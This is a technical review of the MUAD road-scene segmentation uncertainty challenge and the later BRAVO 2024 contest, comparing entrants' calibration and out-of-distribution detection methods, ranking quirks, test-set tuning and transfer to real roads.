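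The contest entry does not mention ATTA's second stage, in which the network briefly retrains on its own predictions for each image. A test on 60 photographs of road hazards measured the effect of each stage, using PEBAL, a stronger OOD detector, in place of plain energy scores. Adapting the normalisation alone raised AUROC from 0.8763 to 0.9084, and adding the retraining raised it to 0.9211. When the full method used only the image's own statistics, without mixing in the recorded ones, AUROC fell to 0.8629, which is worse than with no adaptation. The full method took 2.7 seconds per image instead of 1.2.

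In their 2024 tests on the contest images, Gao and colleagues found that a score with learned weights reached an average precision of 36.08%, compared with 24.10% for a fixed energy function. *Energy-Aware NECO* (2026) still uses energy scores, but its tests cover only a small subset of MUAD, chosen to limit the influence of severe weather, the condition Gao and He were trying to handle.

### Eighth place: dropout ensembles and calibration

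Quentin Bouniot and Hossein Moghaddam, of Télécom Paris, published the most informative set of tests. They started from the baseline design and combined the two averaging methods that Franchi's group tested in 2022.

The separately trained members of a deep ensemble can reach quite different solutions, whereas Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs are variations on a single solution. A dropout ensemble applies MC dropout to every member of a deep ensemble. With four members and ten runs each, for example, it would average 40 predictions per image. The team did not say how many predictions they averaged.

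| Method | mAUROC | mIoU | mAUPR | mFPR | mECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7337 | 0.3690 | 0.1790 | 0.5253 | 0.2880 |
| MC dropout | 0.7794 | 0.4358 | 0.1778 | 0.4791 | 0.1380 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7399 | 0.3764 | 0.1884 | 0.4787 | 0.2521 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.8195 | 0.4547 | 0.2243 | 0.4015 | 0.1093 |
| + temperature scaling | 0.8219 | 0.4544 | 0.2261 | 0.3988 | 0.1005 |
| + polynomial scaling | 0.8356 | 0.4558 | 0.2502 | 0.3898 | 0.0942 |

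The dropout ensemble accounts for 0.0858 of the total mAUROC gain of 0.1019. This is more than the combined gains from MC dropout alone (0.0457) and the deep ensemble alone (0.0062). The deep ensemble's small gain hardly justified the extra training.

The methods in the last two rows recalibrate the result. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number τ before the softmax. If two classes have logits of 4 and 2, the top probability is 0.88. It falls to 0.73 with τ = 2 and rises to 0.98 with τ = 0.5. Here, temperature scaling reduced mECE only from 0.1093 to 0.1005. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also found little benefit when applying it to MC dropout. Scaling narrowed the gaps at intermediate confidence but barely affected the bins near 0 and 1, which held 90% of the pixels.

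Bouniot and Moghaddam's polynomial version is more flexible. They subtracted the lowest logit so that none was negative, and then replaced each resulting value z with

z/τ₁ + (z/τ₂)² + (z/τ₃)³

The squared and cubed terms turn the same difference between two logits into a larger gap when the logits are high. With τ₁ = 2, τ₂ = 5 and no cubed term, logits of 10 and 9 end up 1.26 apart, while logits of 4 and 3 end up only 0.78 apart. Ordinary temperature scaling would give both pairs the same gap. An unfamiliar object that produces low logits for every class would therefore get a lower confidence score, which may be why the polynomial improved mAUROC more than ordinary temperature scaling did.

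Subtracting the lowest logit has another advantage. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, note that adding the same constant to every logit at a pixel leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the output of some calibration methods. In their tests, versions of the methods that were unaffected by such a constant generally had better calibration. Subtracting the lowest logit removes the constant's effect, provided the team did it separately at each pixel.

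The team did not say which images they used to choose the τ values, and values that suit clear validation images may not suit fog. *DA-Cal* (2026), a calibration method for segmentation in new conditions, aims to improve on approaches including temperatures fitted on the original data.

Other studies suggest that the benefits of averaging depend on the weather. Franchi and colleagues found that MC dropout raised the AUROC of a DeepLabV3+ network from 0.6349 to 0.7506 in medium weather but lowered it from 0.8624 to 0.8439 in clear conditions. Lafage and colleagues tested a UNet on clear MUAD images and found that MC dropout raised AUROC from 0.8134 to 0.8316. However, calibration error rose from 0.51% to 1.52% with MC dropout and to 1.58% with a deep ensemble. They attributed the increase to changes made to the images during training. Another possible reason is that averaging tends to lower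 confidence, which helps an overconfident network in fog but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Averaging is also slow. On Cityscapes, *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports 656 milliseconds per image for MC dropout and 59 for the plain network. A dropout ensemble multiplies the MC dropout time by its number of members, a delay that would be hard to accept in a moving car.

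### Ninth place: a calibrated Mask2Former

Shyam Nandan Rai, Fabio Cermelli and Carlo Masone, of the Politecnico di Torino, aimed to calibrate Mask2Former, the region-based architecture that the two leading teams also trained. They had the best mECE in the contest, 0.0531, compared with 0.2880 for the baseline.

They replaced the cross-entropy loss on the class scores with focal loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

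−α(1 − p)^γ · log(p)

with γ = 2 and α = 10. (This α is a fixed scaling factor, unrelated to the seventh-placed entry's.) The factor (1 − p)² is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.9. Once the network is fairly sure of a correct answer, it gains little by becoming surer, so training pushes it less towards extreme confidence. The sixth-placed team's loss also concentrated on hard cases, but it dropped the easy ones entirely.

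The team then applied temperature scaling, which is less straightforward in Mask2Former because each pixel's result combines class scores for whole regions with masks showing where the regions are. They could divide the class scores, the masks or both by a temperature, and found that dividing only the class scores worked best. For class scores C, masks M and temperature t, the confidence at a pixel is the largest class value in

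softmax(C/t)ᵀ · sigmoid(M)

*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), a related paper from the same group, likewise found that a softmax on the class scores and a sigmoid on the masks worked best for finding unfamiliar objects.

The best temperature was 0.5, which makes the class probabilities more extreme. This is unusual because neural networks are usually overconfident, and correcting that takes a temperature above 1. Focal loss may have made the network underconfident, or multiplying by the mask values may have lowered its confidence. The team published no scores for either change alone, so their separate effects are unknown.

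The entry was well calibrated, but its class maps were inaccurate, with an mIoU of 0.3817, barely above the baseline's 0.3690. Calibration and accuracy can differ like this because a network that is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. In a car, such a network's warnings would be reliable but frequent. The entry was better at finding OOD objects than its rank suggests. Its mFPR of 0.3091 was lower than that of any entry from fifth to eighth place, even though the team did not train it on OOD objects.

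## What the ranking can and cannot show

Yu and colleagues report that most entries beat the baseline, and that the top nine did so on nearly every measure. Most entrants kept the baseline's DeepLabV3+ architecture, and many averaged several predictions or altered the training images. The organisers compared the methods to a "bag of tricks" and left open which of them work well together and which conflict.

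The contest offers little evidence on that question, because the entries differ in architecture, training data and post-processing all at once. Tests within a single entry are more informative, and they suggest that a technique can improve one measure while worsening another. Alcover-Couso and colleagues had a network label the test images and then discarded some of its least confident labels. This raised mAUPR from 0.1947 to 0.2486 but lowered mIoU from 0.5022 to 0.4589, while mAUROC barely changed.

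### The order under each measure

Four different entries lead on the five measures. The table below gives the rank of selected entries on each measure, out of 19 rows (16 for mECE, since three entries have no score).

| User | mAUROC (official) | mAUPR | mFPR | mIoU | mECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zuoyi | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | – |
| arui | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| bee | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| rac | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
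| zachtian | 6 | 10 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Shyam671 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| xtz | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Sp4n | 19 | 12 | 19 | 3 | 6 |

The result for OOD detection is fairly robust. The same three entries fill the top three places on mAUROC, mAUPR and mFPR, though in a different order each time. The official ranking is a poor guide to the accuracy of the class map. The entry in last place has the third-best mIoU, and the entry in sixth place has the second-worst.

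"bee" is the most consistent entry, the only one in the top three on every measure. It would be a natural starting point for anyone who needs both a good class map and a good confidence map, but Yu and colleagues do not describe its method. They also do not describe "xtz", which beat the ninth-placed entry on mAUPR and mIoU.

### Fewer than 19 methods

Two of the 19 rows are the baseline and its apparent copy. Two more match partial versions of other entries. All five scores for "dens03" match those of the plain deep ensemble that the eighth-placed team tested, and all five for "Sp4n" match those of the fifth-placed team's single car-biased network before most of its additions. Agreement to four decimal places on five measures is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

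That leaves at most 15 separate entries. There may be fewer, because the user name "h.m" fits the initials of Hossein Moghaddam from the eighth-placed team, although the scores under that name match none of the team's published tests.

Removing the duplicates makes the field look slightly better. "Sp4n" was the only row below the baseline on mAUROC, so all 15 remaining entries beat the baseline, three of them by less than 0.01.

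### Tuning on the test images

Rain, snow and fog were meant to be new to the networks, but entrants had the unlabelled test images while developing their methods, and at least three teams used those images.

The seventh-placed method adjusts its network to each image as it arrives, which is realistic because a car could do the same. The runner-up's team studied the test images before choosing which weather to imitate. The advantage was likely small, since they could probably have guessed rain, snow and fog without them.

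The fifth-placed team went further and trained on the test images, using labels from its own network. A car manufacturer could also train on unlabelled footage of bad weather that it collected, but this team trained on the same scenes, including their OOD objects, that the server used to score its entry. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would cope with weather or objects it had not trained on.

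Entrants could also tune their methods using the server's scores. Alcover-Couso and colleagues, for example, used these scores to compare versions of their method. Their five scores on the 18 July leaderboard are identical to those in the final table, so the server evidently used the same images throughout. More than 700 submissions were scored on the same 240 images, so luck probably contributed to some of the best results. The winner's lead of 0.0001 is therefore meaningless. The gap of 0.058 between fourth and fifth place is much harder to explain by luck.

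### Objects the winner had already seen

The winner's networks had already learned from Cityscapes to recognise trains, motorcycles and bicycles, the most common "unfamiliar" objects in MUAD. It is unclear whether this helped. A network might still label a bicycle correctly and with high confidence, which would lower its mAUROC. Alternatively, its features might separate bicycles so well from people and cars that, after further training on MUAD, none of the remaining classes would fit a bicycle well and confidence would drop as intended.

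The winning score is weak evidence about how a network handles objects it has never encountered. Separate scores for animals, which are not among the Cityscapes classes, would help to settle the question, but Yu and colleagues published only totals.

### From rendered streets to real ones

Franchi and colleagues tested how well training on MUAD's rendered images prepares a network for real photographs. They trained DeepLabV3+ on MUAD, evaluated it on Cityscapes and compared it with networks trained on other datasets. Two of those datasets, GTA (from a video game) and SYNTHIA, are also synthetic.

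| Training images | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76.84% |
| GTA | 32.85% |
| MUAD, colours matched to Cityscapes | 32.12% |
| SYNTHIA | 29.45% |
| MUAD | 16.71% |

Colour matching adjusts the MUAD images so that their distribution of brightness and colour resembles that of Cityscapes. This nearly doubled the score, so differences in brightness and colour caused part of the problem, but most of the gap to the network trained on Cityscapes remained.

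The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MUAD. Its training set has effectively no labels for five of the 19 Cityscapes classes (rider, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle). If the average covers all 19, a network trained on MUAD could score at most 14/19, or 73.7%. A score of 32.12% would then correspond to an average of about 43.6% on the 14 classes the network could learn.

The drop was smaller in depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to each pixel. On KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, a network trained on MUAD estimated 73.1% of distances to within a factor of 1.25, compared with 97.5% for one trained on KITTI.

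A network trained on MUAD's rendered streets may do badly on real ones, but the method that wins on MUAD might still win if every method were trained on photographs. Franchi and colleagues argue this, pointing out that methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real data. But they give no rank correlation, and their segmentation tests compare only three methods. The order of those three also changes with the weather, so agreement with real data in clear conditions would not guarantee agreement in fog.

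Some independent evidence comes from BRAVO, the UNCV workshop's 2024 contest, whose organisers scored entries on both real photographs and artificially altered ones. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.80 between scores on artificial raindrops and scores on real rain, and of 0.69 between scores on artificial objects and scores on real unusual objects.

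This partly supports the idea that synthetic tests can predict the order on real images. The altered images were real photographs with something added, so they were much closer to reality than a fully rendered street. Results on the artificial raindrops also correlated even more strongly with results in real fog (0.88) and real snow (0.85) than with those in real rain, so the raindrops seem to have tested general robustness more than the ability to handle rain.

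### The 2024 BRAVO challenge

The BRAVO organisers avoided several problems with the MUAD ranking. They scored entries on six sets of images, two of real photographs and four of altered Cityscapes images. On the main track, entrants could use only Cityscapes as labelled training data. Each team could have only one account and had to release its model and the code for running it. Cityscapes defined the familiar classes, so a bicycle counted as familiar.

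The ranking used a combined index. Let S be the semantic score, which covers the accuracy of the class map and how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. Let O be the score for detecting OOD objects. Each is itself a harmonic mean of several measures, and the index is

BRAVO = 2SO / (S + O)

The harmonic mean penalises an entry that does well on only one of the two scores. An entry with S = 66.3 and O = 22.5 scored 33.6, although their ordinary average is 44.4.

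A similar index would have changed the 2023 result. If S is mIoU and O is the harmonic mean of mAUROC, mAUPR and 1 − mFPR, "bee" and "arui" tie for first at 0.622, "rac" is third at 0.616, and the winner falls to fourth at 0.597. The comparison is rough because MUAD lacks most of BRAVO's semantic measures, but it shows how much the official result depended on the choice of mAUROC.

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) won BRAVO's main track with a simple method, described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They started from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They added a linear decoder, a single layer that converts the features of each small image patch into class scores, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes.

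This model scored 77.9. Vu and colleagues list 61.2 for the next team and 61.1 for an ensemble from McGill University. The lead may have been smaller, since the table in Kerssies and colleagues includes another rival entry at 67.8.

Pre-training accounts for much of the result. A network using the smallest version of DINOv2 scored 69.9 on the index. A network of the same size with the same decoder, but pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K dataset, scored 54.1. Most of the difference came from OOD detection, where the score fell from 70.6 to 47.6.

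Pre-training may also explain part of the 2023 result. One of the MUAD winner's backbones was InternImage-H, and Vu and colleagues count InternImage among the "vision foundation models" that did well in BRAVO. Zuo's team did not publish a test of how much that backbone contributed on its own.

Heavy pre-training also makes it harder to tell which objects are unfamiliar to a model. DINOv2 was trained without labels for cows or sofas, but its training images probably included many of both. BRAVO's rules restricted labelled driving data but not this kind of exposure, so the doubt about the MUAD winner's Cityscapes training applies to BRAVO's winner too.

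Which decoder was better again depended on the measure. When Kerssies and colleagues replaced the linear decoder on the largest DINOv2 model with a Mask2Former decoder, the OOD score rose from 83.4 to 92.1, but the semantic score fell from 70.0 to 49.7 and the index from 76.1 to 64.5. The semantic score fell even though the labels were slightly more accurate, because the model's confidence separated right labels from wrong ones less well. Among the team's models, the Mask2Former version had the highest AUROC for OOD objects (98.8%, against 97.7% for the winning model), so it would have ranked first under MUAD's rule.

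One of the networks in the McGill ensemble scored 36.0 on its own, and a baseline built on Mask2Former, the ensemble's other architecture, scored 37.7. Combining different architectures therefore helped a great deal, unlike in the MUAD runner-up's experiments, but a single network with better pre-training scored higher than the ensemble.

More labelled data did not clearly help. On a second track, where entrants could train on several driving datasets, the best score was 62.6. The DINOv2 team did not enter that track, so the two tracks' winning scores cannot be compared fairly. Two other teams entered both tracks, and each scored slightly lower with more datasets. One fell from 61.2 to 60.8 and the other from 61.1 to 58.8.

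Across all BRAVO submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). In the MUAD contest, the correlation between mAUROC and mIoU was about 0.6 across the 15 separate entries and about 0.2 among the ten best, although with so few entries either figure could easily be off. Weak MUAD entries were often weak at both tasks, but among the stronger ones, performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on the other.

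The results don't allow a direct comparison of the 2023 and 2024 winners. The images, training data and familiar classes differed between the two contests, and nobody has published a score for the DINOv2 model on the MUAD contest images.

The workshop announced another BRAVO contest for 2025 in *[CfP] Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision Workshop & Challenge at CVPR 2025*. A report of its results is hard to find, so the 2024 edition is the more useful comparison.

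### Later results on MUAD and on real roads

Researchers have continued to use MUAD, but mostly without its bad-weather images. In their 2025 tests on the clear-weather images, Lafage and colleagues found that a UNet reached its best scores on different validation measures at different points in training, so their software saves a separate copy of the network for each measure. This supports the MUAD winner's decision to use different networks for the class map and the confidence map.

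The same tests suggest that detecting unfamiliar objects and detecting ordinary mistakes are separate abilities. One test measured the share of pixels a system could keep if it discarded its least confident ones until at most 5% of the remaining labels were wrong. The plain UNet could keep 96.84%. Adding Monte Carlo dropout lowered this to 94.32%, even though it improved the AUROC for OOD objects. A deep ensemble improved both measures, keeping 98.53% of pixels.

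*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* reports a related result for a network built on SAM2, a large pre-trained model. On ordinary Cityscapes images, Monte Carlo dropout raised the calibration error from 0.95% to 1.30%, but also raised the share of wrong pixels that the network marked as uncertain from 76.18% to 80.18%.

A 2026 result on MUAD questions whether averaging is necessary at all. *Energy-Aware NECO* combines two scores from a single run of the network. One is the energy score that the seventh-placed team used. The other measures how much of a pixel's feature vector h lies along the main directions of variation in familiar data:

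‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

Here μ is the average feature vector for familiar pixels, and P projects onto those main directions. If h − μ has length 5 and its projection has length 3, the ratio is 0.6. A low ratio suggests an unfamiliar object.

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.8539, compared with 0.8171 for energy alone and 0.8124 for an ensemble. But the ensemble was better at very high recall, which matters if a car must detect almost every unfamiliar pixel.

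These numbers cannot be compared with the 2023 ranking because the test largely avoided severe weather and treated 19 classes as familiar. If those are the first 19 in MUAD's class list, they include bicycles, motorcycles and trains.

ISSU, a dataset of Indian street scenes presented at the CVPR 2025 conference, is a more demanding test for real roads. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues labelled the 19 Cityscapes classes and unfamiliar objects on or near the road, such as tyres, potholes, animals and piles of sand. They left common local sights such as auto-rickshaws out of the scoring, so their unfamiliar objects are closer to what a driver would find unexpected than MUAD's bicycles are.

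Laskar and colleagues trained methods on either Indian roads or Cityscapes and tested them on Indian roads. One method, UNO, builds on Mask2Former and learns from extra examples of unfamiliar objects. Its false positive rate at 95% recall was 3.0% when trained on Indian roads and 92.9% when trained on Cityscapes. Its mIoU on familiar classes fell only from 73.7% to 68.1%, so a test of ordinary segmentation would have revealed little of the failure.

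Unlike MUAD, the dataset also has a measure that combines the two tasks. It computes IoU after the OOD detector has flagged pixels, so every false alarm on a road or a car lowers the score. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, UNO scored 68.4% when trained on Indian roads and 12.0% when trained on Cityscapes. At that threshold, the Cityscapes-trained network flags so much of the scene that its good class map is of little use.

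The best method also depended on the training data. On the road surface alone, when both methods were trained on images of Indian roads, UNO had a lower false-positive rate (1.2%) than PixOOD (4.3%), which evaluates each pixel separately. When both were trained on Cityscapes, PixOOD had a rate of 5.1%, while UNO's rose to 90.8%.

Poor visibility and unfamiliar objects, the combination MUAD's designers set out to test, also caused serious problems for some of the strongest methods on real roads. When trained on Indian roads without extra examples of unfamiliar objects, RbA, the region-based method of Nayal and colleagues, had a false positive rate of 5.59% in daylight and 97.44% in a subset with night, dawn, rain and fog.
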